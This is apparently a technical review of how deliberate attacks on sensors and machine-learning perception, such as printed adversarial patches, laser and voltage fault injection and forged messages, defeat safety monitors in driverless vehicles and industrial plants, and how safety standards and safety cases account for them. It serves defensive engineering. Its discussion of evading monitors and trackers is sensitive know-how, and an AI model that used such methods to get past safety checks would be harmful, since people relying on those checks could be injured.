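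Diagnosability is closer to worst-case coverage than the monitor scores are, because it holds for any combination of faults up to the limit. However, the limit is on the number of false reports, and a single action by an attacker may cause several. Aiming a laser at the lidar falsifies one report, which is within this system's limit. Leaving an oddly shaped object on the road may cause false reports from both the camera and the lidar, which exceeds the limit. An attacker who breaks into the computer that processes all three sensors can make every check pass.

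As in the residual tests, an attacker can hide a small error in one report within the tolerance that each check allows for noise. Antonante and colleagues define a weaker kind of check for such cases, which always passes when nothing is wrong but may pass when something is. They describe it as the easiest kind to build. If all three checks are of this kind, one false camera report can produce the same three passes as no fault, so the system isn't even 1-diagnosable. The attack that slightly shifted bounding boxes exploits the same weakness.

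Detecting that a report is false is easier than identifying which one. If a false report always disagrees with a correct one, at least one check fails whenever one or two of the three reports are false. A car that slows down after any failed check would therefore be protected against an attacker who controls two sensors, though that attacker could also make it slow down at will. Antonante and colleagues leave the choice of reaction to the system's designer.

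The method also extends to checks that follow an object over time. In one example, if the system is more than 70 per cent confident that an object is a cyclist, its confidence must stay above 60 per cent for the next five frames. This rule catches a sudden change from cyclist to another classification, but an attacker who keeps the confidence at 65 per cent from the start never triggers it.

### What the road takes away from the attacker

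Many attacks that succeed on a computer fail outdoors. An attacker who alters an image file controls every pixel, but an attack on the road has to work at a distance, from changing viewpoints, and across the many pictures a car takes each second.

At 70 kilometres an hour, SMIRK first evaluates whether to brake about 78 metres from the obstacle. At that distance, a patch 50 centimetres wide is only about 6 pixels across in the camera image, compared with 45 at 10 metres, so most of a finely printed pattern disappears. But distance also makes the network's task harder. In Borg and colleagues' final test, SMIRK missed 0.6 per cent of the pictures of children within 80 metres and 24 per cent of those farther away. With so little detail available to the network, an attacker may need to change very little.

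Timing can be a stronger constraint. Many driving systems use a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame and ignores brief errors. *ControlLoc* (2024) reports that an attack on object detection alone must succeed in at least 98 per cent of 60 consecutive frames to get past the tracker, which allows only one failure. If an attack fools each frame with an independent probability of 90 per cent, its chance of meeting that requirement is 1.4 per cent; at 99 per cent, the chance rises to 88 per cent. Successive frames from a moving car are similar, so successes and failures come in runs. The real chance could therefore be considerably higher or lower.

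*ControlLoc* avoids the requirement by attacking the detection and tracking stages together. Its printed patch is meant to make a tracked object appear to move into or out of the car's path. The attacker doesn't need to know how the tracker works internally, so keeping its design secret wouldn't stop the attack.

The designer decides how many times an attack has to succeed. SMIRK can brake after one accepted picture and ignores an object permanently after one rejected picture, so one wrong decision can be enough for the attacker in either case. Requiring 60 consistent pictures would make the attack much harder, but at 30 pictures a second it would also delay the response to a real pedestrian by about two seconds, and a car at 70 kilometres an hour travels 39 metres in that time.

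Using several viewpoints at once avoids that delay. *AD²* (2026) proposes a detector that learns how images from cameras with overlapping views normally fit together and change over time. This should work best against someone who tampers with one camera, because the others still show the real scene. But a printed object in the road appears in every camera that faces it. If the attack works from all those angles, the system will get the same wrong result from each camera.

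Limited knowledge of a system does little to constrain an attacker who can rehearse the attack. SMIRK's code and training pictures are public, and Antonante and colleagues ran their experiments on Baidu's Apollo, which is also open source. If the system is closed, an attacker could buy a car that uses it and test patches on a private road.

These conditions rule out some attacks, but nobody has shown that they rule out all of them. They also matter less to an attacker who doesn't care which car is affected. If a roadside patch works on only 1.4 per cent of passing cars and 1,000 cars pass in a day, it affects about 14 of them. The patch stays up if the other 986 simply discard the odd reading, but a road crew could remove it if those cars recorded the brief disagreement and reported its location.

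## How safety and security standards divide the question

Standards committees have mostly decided whether a forged safety message, a laser aimed at a chip or a patch by the roadside is a safety problem or a security problem. Under safety standards, engineers consider whether an attack is foreseeable and then turn to security standards, which rate attacks by a different method. Neither IEC 61508 nor ISO 26262 has a method for including an attack in a coverage figure.

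### Malevolent action in IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects all of the few clauses on security in the binding parts of IEC 61508. Developers must identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find such action reasonably foreseeable, they should carry out a security threat analysis, and if that reveals threats, a vulnerability analysis. The notes refer to IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial control system security, for guidance. The safety manual for a piece of software must also describe any security measures its developers have taken.

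The hardware part contains the rules for claiming diagnostic coverage but has no clause on security, so a designer can claim 99 per cent coverage for a comparator without considering an attacker.

An intruder can undermine the safety calculation without defeating any detector. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* gives the example of a chemical reactor that engineers expect to overheat no more than once a year. Suppose its shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 uses. A shutdown would then fail, on average, once in 1,000 years. If an intruder makes the reactor overheat every day, that average drops to once in less than three years, even though the shutdown system works as well as before.

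IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants such as refineries, goes further by requiring a security risk assessment in every case and a design that is resilient against the risks found. But it also treats coverage and security separately. One clause on software documentation suggests comparing analogue sensors "to improve the diagnostic coverage" and lists the security of communications as a different item. An attacker who controls all the sensors can pass that comparison, as in the example of the three thermometers.

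IEC 61508 requires engineers to analyse and document threats, but it doesn't require any specific protection. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* concludes that these requirements would not eliminate weaknesses that investigators had already found in nuclear plants, such as operators charging phones from USB ports in the control room.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on the first two parts is due to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives an expected publication date of early 2027. According to IEC's new scope statement, the series has no binding requirements on malevolent action outside the hazard and risk analysis. IEC has added requirements on diagnostic functions and common cause failures to the hardware part, but that part repeats the exclusion, so the stricter rules for detectors apply only to faults.

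In a somewhat firmer 2025 draft, IEC called it "essential" to take protective measures throughout a system's life if an assessment had identified a foreseeable cybersecurity risk. The final draft's scope statement no longer contains that sentence.

### Cars and artificial intelligence

ISO 26262 requires even less. It calls for effective communication between safety engineers and related disciplines, such as cybersecurity (Ward, 2019, *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*). A non-binding annex suggests points at which the two teams could share information. In the same exchange, the safety engineer Martyn Thomas said it was satisfactory for a safety standard to require only that security be considered, but pointed out that this leaves developers looking for an approved way to comply. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, followed in 2021.

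ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on functional safety and artificial intelligence, covers adversarial examples in the most detail. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. Ordinary IT security standards deal with inputs that break the software itself, for example by overflowing a buffer. The report warns that following existing standards is not enough for inputs that make a model give a wrong answer while the software runs normally. It advises developers to work out how such attacks would affect safety before choosing countermeasures. It lists several countermeasures and notes that two of them, MagNet and Defense-GAN, have failed in some scenarios.

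The report also allows developers to leave out protection in some cases if the only possible victims are the attackers themselves. This would not apply to a truck owner who disables a speed limiter, because other road users are also at risk. Like the standards, the report does not cover the attack itself, and a note excludes the control of malevolent action arising from a cybersecurity threat.

Binding rules for machine learning and similar techniques are being drafted. IEC's 2025 draft of IEC 61508 requires developers who use these techniques to meet the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, an unfinished technical specification. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the specification's first part as requirements for use alongside functional safety standards. BSI describes the specification's treatment of security as "general considerations" on how threats can affect the safety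 of an AI system. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026, so the revised IEC 61508 may be published before all of the specification it relies on.

ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, applies to AI in cars. Its scope covers systematic errors, random hardware errors and AI elements whose outputs are not good enough, but it does not list attacks.

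### From attack factors to a risk value

Security engineers have no failure rate to start from, so they rate how hard an attack is. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines attack feasibility as the ease of successfully carrying out an attack. It expresses risk in terms of feasibility and impact, the estimated size of the harm. Neither definition includes how often attackers try.

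One way to rate an attack's feasibility is to score it on five factors, with more points for a harder attack. The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating IT security. A total of 13 points or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

A truck owner might try to disable the speed limiter by disturbing the voltage of its control unit. The first person to try this has to find the right moment and equipment settings, but once that person publishes the procedure, other owners can follow it.

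| Factor | First attacker | Points | After publication | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One to six months | 17 | One day to a week | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the unit | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 30 | | 8 |
| Feasibility | Very low | | High | |

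A speeding truck can kill, so the impact is severe. Companies then look up the impact and feasibility ratings in a matrix. In a typical matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 2 if feasibility is very low, 3 if it is low, 4 if it is medium and 5 if it is high. The first attacker's risk value is therefore 2, and the later attackers' is 5.

The points for time jump from 4 for an attack that takes up to a month to 17 for one that takes slightly longer. If the first attacker needed four weeks instead of five, the total would fall from 30 to 17, and feasibility would rise from very low to medium. Few engineers could estimate the time that precisely.

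The risk value also depends on how feasibility is rated. The standard describes three methods, and *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci) cites an earlier study that found them neither equivalent nor interchangeable. One of the other methods considers only how close the attacker must get, and rates the feasibility of any attack that requires physical contact as very low. Under that method, the truck's risk value would stay at 2 after publication, even if thousands of owners had the instructions.

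Costantino and colleagues add that the standard sets no thresholds for action. Two companies that arrive at the same risk value can treat it differently and both comply.

### Security levels in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 rates protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand. Engineers divide a plant into zones, choose a target security level for each, and compare that target with the level the installed equipment achieves.

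| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks the rules casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

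Security levels are numbered like safety integrity levels (SILs) but measure something different. In continuous operation, SIL 3 means between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. Security level 3 has no corresponding range, and a plant may well need SIL 3 equipment in a zone with security level 2.

A security level is closer to a threat model than to a coverage figure, because it describes what the attacker has and wants. But it is too general to determine which attacks that attacker can carry out. For example, "moderate resources" might or might not include a laser that can disturb a processor. The level also applies to the zone's defences as a whole. If an intruder gets past them and reaches a PROFIsafe message, the checksum will not detect a well-chosen change, whatever the zone's security level.

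### Why a rating can't be added to a failure rate

Suppose the truck's control unit has 10⁻⁸ undetected dangerous failures an hour, and the attack has a risk value of 5. The two can't be added, because the 5 only ranks this risk above those with lower values and isn't a number of events per hour.

Numbers that only rank things can't be meaningfully added, because how the sum compares with other risks depends on the labels. A company could label its five risk values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5 without changing their order. Two risks in the second category add up to 4 on either scale. That equals one risk in the fourth category on the original scale, but only half of one on the new scale.

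To turn the rating into a rate, an engineer would need to know how many owners will try the attack and how often they will succeed. That depends on fuel prices, delivery deadlines, police checks and whether someone sells a ready-made tool. The engineer could guess, but would have nothing like the component data used to estimate a hardware failure rate. The IET, a British engineering institution, lists the difference between quantitative and qualitative assessments of likelihood among the main challenges where safety and security overlap.

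Ratings are still useful for deciding which attack to deal with first. Even without a rate, a company can see that it matters more to protect the speed limiter than the radio.

### Ratings that go out of date

The speed limiter's risk value rose from 2 to 5 without any change to the truck. Breier and Hou described the same effect in real attacks on car components.

AI tools could lower the point total even if nobody publishes the procedure. If they let a proficient attacker find it in a month, time would fall from 17 points to 4 and expertise from 6 to 3. The total would then fall from 30 to 14, and feasibility would rise to medium. The control unit's coverage of random faults would not change.

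Such tools can't give an attacker a laser to aim at a car's chips or an hour alone with the car, so the points for equipment and opportunity should change more slowly. Ratings that depend mostly on time and expertise are therefore the first to check.

The rules on updating ratings are incomplete. UN Regulation 155, which makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types, requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) found that the standard doesn't explain how. The standard applies the threat analysis during concept development and mentions only in a side note that engineers can update threat scenarios later.

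Grimm and colleagues propose a continuous process that responds to each new weakness. If the weakness belongs to an attack path the company has already analysed, engineers revise the path's feasibility rating. Otherwise, they have overlooked a threat and must add it to the analysis. The process needs information from suppliers, who know their components best but usually share as little as possible with their customers.

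Failure rates can also be wrong or out of date, but wear gives some warning because engineers see more returned parts and can revise the figure. A published attack can change the feasibility rating of every vehicle of the same model in a day.

### Legal duties in the European Union

European law now requires protection against attacks on some safety systems. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their protection must include technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks, including adversarial examples.

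These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. According to Costantino and colleagues, UN Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2022 and to all newly registered vehicles since July 2024.

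The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect safety-related hardware, software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks call for it. Machines must collect evidence of both legitimate and illegitimate interventions in the relevant hardware and software. Such a record could help with the problem seen in the Rowhammer experiments, where a burst of corrected memory errors revealed the attacker's search only if someone was monitoring the errors.

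Both laws require protection that is adequate against someone who intends harm, and neither sets a detection rate. A manufacturer who reports 99 per cent diagnostic coverage has not shown that its protection meets this requirement.

### Safety analysis inside a secure environment

The IEC tried to coordinate safety and security engineering in its guide IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019). According to the summary in Ladkin's *IEC TR 63069* (2019), security engineers first establish a "security environment". Safety engineers then analyse the hazards within it and assume that it takes care of cybersecurity.

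There are good reasons to keep the safety and security analyses separate. A coverage figure is valid only for the faults assumed in calculating it, and adding a guess about attackers would make it less reliable without making the system safer. A security team may have to respond to a new vulnerability within days, whereas a safety assessment can stay in force for years. If every new attack reopened the hardware calculation, engineers would either repeat it constantly or hesitate to install security updates. The security team can also treat the assumption as an instruction, because it specifies exactly what the safety team is relying on.

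The guide's critics object to its assumptions about security, not to having two methods. *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* accepts that security countermeasures should be effective, but finds a lot wrong with assuming that they are when evaluating safety functions. Thomas (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, argues that the guide in effect defines the security environment as one with no vulnerabilities that could affect safety. Everyone would like such an environment, he writes, but the definition doesn't help anyone build one or prove that they have one.

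The safety calculation treats a plant's defences against intruders as perfect, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose an intruder has a 1 in 100 chance each year of getting through the defences, and then always disables a SIL 3 safety function. That is about 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, some ten times the SIL 3 limit. The 1 in 100 is invented, and nobody could measure it the way they measure a component's failure rate. But the defences would have to fail less than about once in 1,000 years to stay within the limit.

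Squair (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, points out that security countermeasures can interfere with safety, and that security engineers may not know which ones do if safety engineers ignore security. One example is the rule that disables a chip after ten alarms. Someone who understands both safety and security has to choose the number of alarms.

Responsibility for security can also go unassigned even when each document is reasonable on its own. The OPC Foundation's specification for safety communication describes no measures against malevolent attacks, and its compliance tests omit security on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms provide it. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) covers malicious actions against safety controls but excludes deliberate changes to the hardware, such as rewiring or exchanging components. According to IEC 61511, the duty to assess security risks may fall on the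 plant's owner instead of the supplier, although it is usually the supplier who knows how the detector works.

The safety team for a lockstep processor might inject random faults, measure 99 per cent coverage and stop there. The security team might protect the keys and the network, and rate the feasibility of a voltage attack as very low because it requires physical contact. Both teams could easily follow their own standards in this way without testing whether the comparator catches a fault that someone has chosen. Wiersma and Pareja ran tests of that kind when they attacked two ASIL D chips.

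Companies can avoid this outcome even with separate standards. The communication that ISO 26262 requires could include a list of every detector in the safety concept and who is responsible for attacking each one. Both standards allow such a list, but neither requires it.

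## Putting attack into a safety case: one number or two arguments

A driverless truck can injure someone whether glare or a saboteur blinds its camera, so its safety case has to address both. The engineers writing it could measure resistance to attack as a probability and add it to the failure rate, or they could leave the coverage figure unchanged and make a separate argument about attackers.

### Effort in place of time

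In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) set out how such a probability might work. They were dissatisfied with the Orange Book, a US Department of Defense scheme that ranked computer systems by the safeguards their designers had included. Higher-ranked systems might well have been more secure, but the rank did not show how well a system would resist an attack, and attack feasibility ratings don't show this either.

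Reliability engineers usually measure failures against operating time. Littlewood and colleagues argued that time is rarely the right scale for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They replaced it with the attacker's effort, which can include money, hours, skill and practice on another copy of the system. If E is the effort that the next breach takes, the security function is

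R(e) = P(E > e)

This is the probability that the system still holds after attackers have spent effort e. In the simplest case, every unit of effort has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and

R(e) = exp(−e/m)

where m is the mean effort to a breach.

A message authentication tag fits this formula closely if effort means the number of guesses. For a 24-bit tag, m is about 16.8 million. An attacker making 1,000 guesses a second makes 3.6 million in an hour, so the probability that none of them succeeds is exp(−0.21), or 81 per cent. The length of the tag determines m here, but for most other defences someone has to measure it by letting people attack them.

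Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, ran two experiments on how to measure effort and reward. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and finally invent new ones. During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed the exponential formula. According to *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, the attackers were students and the mean time between breaches was four hours. At that rate, a system has a 78 per cent chance of surviving one hour of attack and a 14 per cent chance of surviving eight.

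Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability methods might apply, but only their evidence from the standard attack phase supports this. They expected few successes while attackers were learning or inventing. Someone looking for the blind region of an unfamiliar detector is learning or inventing, so a constant rate may describe that search poorly.

### Failure rates for machine-learning models

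*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) applies reliability terms to image classifiers under attack. The thesis defines the failure rate as the expected number of failures over time, and survival time as how long a system works before it fails. It also introduces a measure that predicts failure under attack, so that designers can reject vulnerable models early. Meyers found that common measures of robustness poorly predict how models perform against real attackers, and that machine-learning systems fall far short of safety-critical standards.

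Comparing these results with safety standards needs care, because the experiments measure time as computing time. If an attack program produces 80 wrong answers in 200 seconds, that is 1,440 failures an hour, while the limit for SIL 3 is 10⁻⁷ an hour. But the attack rate assumes an attack that never stops, whereas the SIL 3 limit covers ordinary operation. A computer twice as fast would also double the attack rate without any change to the model.

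The figure is more useful when read as failures per unit of the attacker's effort. A designer can then use it to find which of two models fails sooner under the same attack on the same computer, and can act on that without knowing how often anyone will attack.

### Attackers who learn, and attacks that nobody counts

Littlewood and colleagues raised most of the objections to their own proposal. One is that attackers change what they do. They try the most promising ideas first, which should make success rarer as the effort grows, but they also learn from failed attempts, which should make it more common. The two effects might cancel out and leave the exponential formula roughly right. Littlewood and colleagues didn't know whether this happens and called for experiments.

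Some attacks are also unknown, even to the attacker, until somebody invents them. Reliability engineers can often assume a fixed operational profile, in which each kind of input keeps the same probability. Littlewood and colleagues argued that this assumption never holds in security, because attackers abandon methods that have failed and move to ones nobody had considered.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, replies that adapting usually takes money or effort. An attacker with perfect knowledge who can switch methods freely is hard to model, but real attackers have limits, and these make probabilities useful in practice. The reply is convincing when switching means buying a laser or breaking into another building. It is weaker for image detectors, where switching may only mean rewriting a formula, as it did for Carlini and Wagner.

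A harder problem for safety detectors is that the first breach can make later ones easy. Littlewood and colleagues noted that some weaknesses produce clusters of breaches. If finding a pattern that a monitor accepts takes a mean of 100 days, that figure describes only the effort for the first attack. Spread over 1,000 trucks that use the same monitor, the search averages a tenth of a day per truck.

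The frequency of attacks is a separate difficulty. Suppose a breach takes 100 days of effort on average. If attackers spend 10 days a year on the system, expect about one breach in ten years; if they spend 1,000 days a year, expect about ten breaches a year. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately left out this conversion from effort to breach rate because they thought it more natural to treat security as the ability to resist a given effort than to average over all the efforts attackers might make. That is a good reason to publish R(e), but a safety target in failures per hour still requires the conversion.

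They also suggested treating the probabilities as degrees of belief, which don't require a long record of past attacks. The system's owner and the attacker would then have different probabilities for the same breach, because the owner doesn't know which attacks will come and the attacker doesn't know which will work. Treating them this way makes it legitimate to write a number down, but it doesn't help an assessor who receives two estimates that differ by a factor of 100, both from competent engineers, and has no data to help choose between them.

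### What observation can settle

Herley's main argument, which applies to security claims in general, is that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no number of years without one shows that it is secure, because an attack may still come. For example, he had used a six-character password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but that doesn't prove the password was safe.

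One successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is sufficient for security, but nobody can refute the claim that it is necessary, because that would require a system known to be secure without it. New evidence can therefore add to the list of necessary measures but never remove anything from it.

Comparing results with and without a measure may not help either. Herley points out that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. In safety engineering, an unnecessary measure can also cause harm, since even a useful detector such as SMIRK's rejects some real pedestrians.

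Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because people can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. Compare two claims about a camera monitor:

- The monitor is secure against attack.
- An attacker who has a copy of the monitor, and can place one printed square up to 11 centimetres wide on a shelf, can't make it accept a dangerous picture.

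A single accepted picture refutes the second claim. Mathematical proofs need the same treatment. Herley notes that if we wrongly assume attackers can't do something, we find out when one of them does it, but no observation can refute an assumption that they can.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories should. A safety case can include claims like the second one if somebody keeps looking for counterexamples and has the authority to change the case when they find one. Herley's argument applies to both words and numbers. "The probability of a breach is 1 in 1,000" and "the system is adequately protected" are equally hard to test until someone adds the conditions.

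### How a security claim enters a safety case

In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) went claim by claim through an outline safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump, to work out how taking attackers into account changes an existing case. The hazards stayed the same, but they had to reassess the chance that a hazard would lead to an accident.

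The table adapts part of their analysis and adds examples of the evidence that a detector's designers might supply.

| Claim about the device | What security adds | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It delivers its service safely | A threat model, and a claim that the device doesn't help people attack it or anything else | Attack scenarios; proof of any outside protection that the case relies on |
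| It is configured correctly | Deliberate misconfiguration | Access controls; records of every change |
| The supplied device matches the one evaluated | Tampering on the way to the customer | Signed software; checks on delivery |
| It has the required safety properties | Security functions that might interfere with safety | Diagnostic coverage tests, repeated with the security functions switched on |
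| Its designers have dealt with weaknesses and hazards | Malicious code added by development tools; test findings that someone deliberately withheld | Certificates; adaptive attacks by independent testers |
| It will remain adequate | Protection that weakens as attackers improve | Incident reports; dates for review |

Diagnostic coverage appears in only one row, but that row depends on the others. Suppose a monitor caught 90 per cent of natural anomalies in a test. To claim that it will catch the same share in use, an engineer must assume that the installed monitor is the one that was tested and that its pictures come from the camera. Security claims about delivery and the network support those assumptions.

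In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a "defeater", and want authors to search for defeaters explicitly. An attack can defeat a claim directly, for example by getting a picture accepted when the claim rules that out. It can also break the link between the evidence and the claim. If an intruder replaces the camera's pictures, the test result of 90 per cent is still correct, but it no longer applies to the pictures the monitor receives. This kind of defeater is easy to overlook because no test result changes.

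Engineers can keep the security argument in the safety case or write a separate one. Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite, in *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach for the Assurance*, discuss a cybersecurity case for connected vehicles that would resemble a safety case but differ in significant ways. A separate security argument works only if the safety case lists the exact security claims it relies on and somebody tells the safety team when one fails.

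Whether the safety case uses one number or two arguments, the people who judge the claims need to work together. Guidance from the University of York recommends a hazard study in which safety and security experts use an extended list of prompts. It takes both kinds of expert to estimate how likely an attacker is to exploit a weakness and how the countermeasures would affect safety.

Bloomfield and colleagues' method shows where the evidence belongs, but engineers still have to judge how much security is enough. UK safety law often requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and Bloomfield and colleagues expected that showing this for security risks "will be problematical".

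### A pooled coverage figure

The two approaches are easier to compare on one example. Imagine a driverless truck in a warehouse. A neural network looks for people in the camera's pictures, and a monitor stops the truck if a picture looks unreliable. In tests, the monitor catches 900 of 1,000 dangerous natural anomalies, such as glare and dirt on the lens. It also catches 980 of 1,000 attack images that a known program produced before the test. Its designers add the results together:

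(900 + 980) / 2,000 = 94 per cent

The monitor's coverage would be 94 per cent in a warehouse where exactly half of all dangerous pictures came from the attack program, because its coverage is 98 per cent on those pictures and 90 per cent without an attacker. An adaptive attacker won't use the program's pictures if most of them fail, so neither 98 nor 94 per cent describes the monitor's coverage against such an attacker.

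The pooled figure also depends on how many pictures of each kind the designers happen to include.

| Natural anomalies | Attack images | Pooled coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 90 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 94 per cent |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 97.2 per cent |

Attack images cost almost nothing once the program exists, so the designers could raise the figure to 97.2 per cent without touching the monitor.

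Pooling makes the safety calculation wrong even if nobody ever attacks. Suppose a dangerous natural anomaly occurs once in 1,000 hours. With 90 per cent coverage, the monitor misses one every 10,000 hours. An engineer who used the pooled 94 per cent would report one miss in about 16,700 hours, although the truck would be no safer.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Now suppose the designers retrain the monitor on the attack images it missed, and it catches all of 300 new ones from the same program. If it really missed 1 per cent of such images, the chance of a clean run would be

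0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9 per cent

The designers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rough rule, the upper bound at this confidence level is 3/n after n trials without a miss.

The calculation is sound if the 300 images are independent random draws and future images come from the same distribution. Independence can fail even in the laboratory if the program made all 300 from ten photographs, since they may then provide little more evidence than ten images would. The assumption about future images fails in the warehouse, because an attacker with a copy of the monitor searches for a picture that it accepts. This is the missing operational profile that Littlewood and colleagues described.

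If the retrained monitor still misses one in 1,000 of the program's own images, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 trials will include none of the images it misses. An attacker needs only one such image and can use it repeatedly. Three million clean trials would put the miss rate below one in a million for that program, but worst-case coverage could still be zero.

### The truck's risk as one number

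To follow Littlewood and colleagues, the designers would measure effort. Say they give five testers a copy of the monitor and up to 20 days each. Four of them find a printed pattern that the monitor accepts, after 3, 5, 8 and 14 days, and the fifth finds nothing in 20. If success is equally likely on every day of work, the estimated mean effort is the total effort divided by the number of successes:

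(3 + 5 + 8 + 14 + 20) / 4 = 12.5 days

The monitor would then have a 67 per cent chance of resisting an attacker who spends five days on it. With only four successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean runs from about 5 to 46 days.

The designers can use this figure to compare two versions of the monitor if equally skilled testers attack both. They can't yet add it to the rate of missed natural anomalies, because they don't know how many people will try. If the truck runs round the clock, a guess of one successful attack in ten years raises the total rate of undetected dangerous pictures by 11 per cent, and a guess of one a year more than doubles it. The tests provide no evidence for either guess, so adding the two rates would replace a measured figure with one that depends mostly on opinion.

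### The same truck with two arguments

Alternatively, the designers make one argument about natural anomalies, consisting of step 1, and a separate argument about attackers, consisting of steps 2 to 6.

1. **Coverage of natural anomalies.** The monitor detects at least 88 per cent of the dangerous natural anomalies that occur in this warehouse. The evidence is the test with 900 detections out of 1,000, which supports 88 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The designers also have to show how they collected the anomalies, how often each kind occurs and how many harmless pictures the monitor rejects.

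2. **Threat model.** The attacker is a visitor or employee who wants the truck to hit someone. This person can carry printed patterns into the warehouse, connect to its network and practise on an identical truck elsewhere, but can't open the truck's locked housing. The evidence includes visitor rules, inspection of the lock and the results of a joint hazard study.

3. **Reach and proven bounds.** The camera attaches a 64-bit authentication tag to each picture, so an attacker on the network who lacks the key can replace a picture only by guessing a tag. This claim needs evidence about how the manufacturer creates and stores the keys. Printed patterns are different, because nothing stops a visitor from holding one up. The designers have a certificate for small patches, but it covers only 60 per cent of the test pictures and a visitor can choose the scene, so they don't rely on it.

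4. **Adaptive tests.** Four of the five testers got a printed pattern past the monitor within 14 days. The designers therefore make no claim that the monitor detects such patterns, and they record the result so that nobody adds the claim later. The 98 per cent result stays in the file as a check that future versions still resist an old attack.

5. **Limit on damage.** The truck can't exceed walking pace, and a pressure-sensitive bumper stops it on contact. The bumper's wires run directly to the brakes inside the locked housing, so an attacker who deceives the camera can't disable it. The designers measure the stopping distance and the force on a person with the heaviest permitted load. Random failures of the bumper go into the ordinary hardware calculation.

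6. **Triggers for revision.** A leaked key or a change to the network reopens step 3. A new published attack or a retrained monitor reopens step 4, and retraining also reopens step 1. A heavier load or a higher speed reopens step 5. If the warehouse starts to admit the public, the designers have to return to the threat model. The argument about attackers also expires on a fixed date, even if none of these events has occurred.

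The fixed date accounts for attacks getting easier over time. *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) describes increasingly sophisticated attackers and simple attacks that have become a commodity.

Separate arguments give the designers no total to help them decide whether to spend money on a better camera or a better lock, and an assessor has to judge whether the damage that remains in step 5 is acceptable. A single number would make the camera and the lock look easier to compare, but it would depend on the guess about attack frequency. With separate arguments, the assessor can at least see which claims rest on measurements and which rest on judgement.

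Effort measurements are still useful in step 4. Suppose each of the five testers had worked for 20 days and found no bypass. If success is equally likely on every day of work, 100 days without a bypass imply a mean effort of at least 33 days to find one, with 95 per cent confidence. The designers could then claim some temporary resistance to attackers with similar skills and a few days to try. They couldn't claim coverage of 100 per cent, and the first bypass would invalidate the resistance claim for every truck with the same monitor.

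### When the monitor earns no security credit

The monitor gets no credit against an attacker who can reach its input if no certificate or cryptographic bound covers what that attacker can produce, and adaptive tests have either found a bypass or never been run. This holds even if the monitor scores perfectly against a fixed set of attack images. In the example, the monitor gets no credit against a visitor with a printed pattern. The credit against an attacker on the network belongs to the tag, because the tag would reject the same forged pictures with the monitor switched off.

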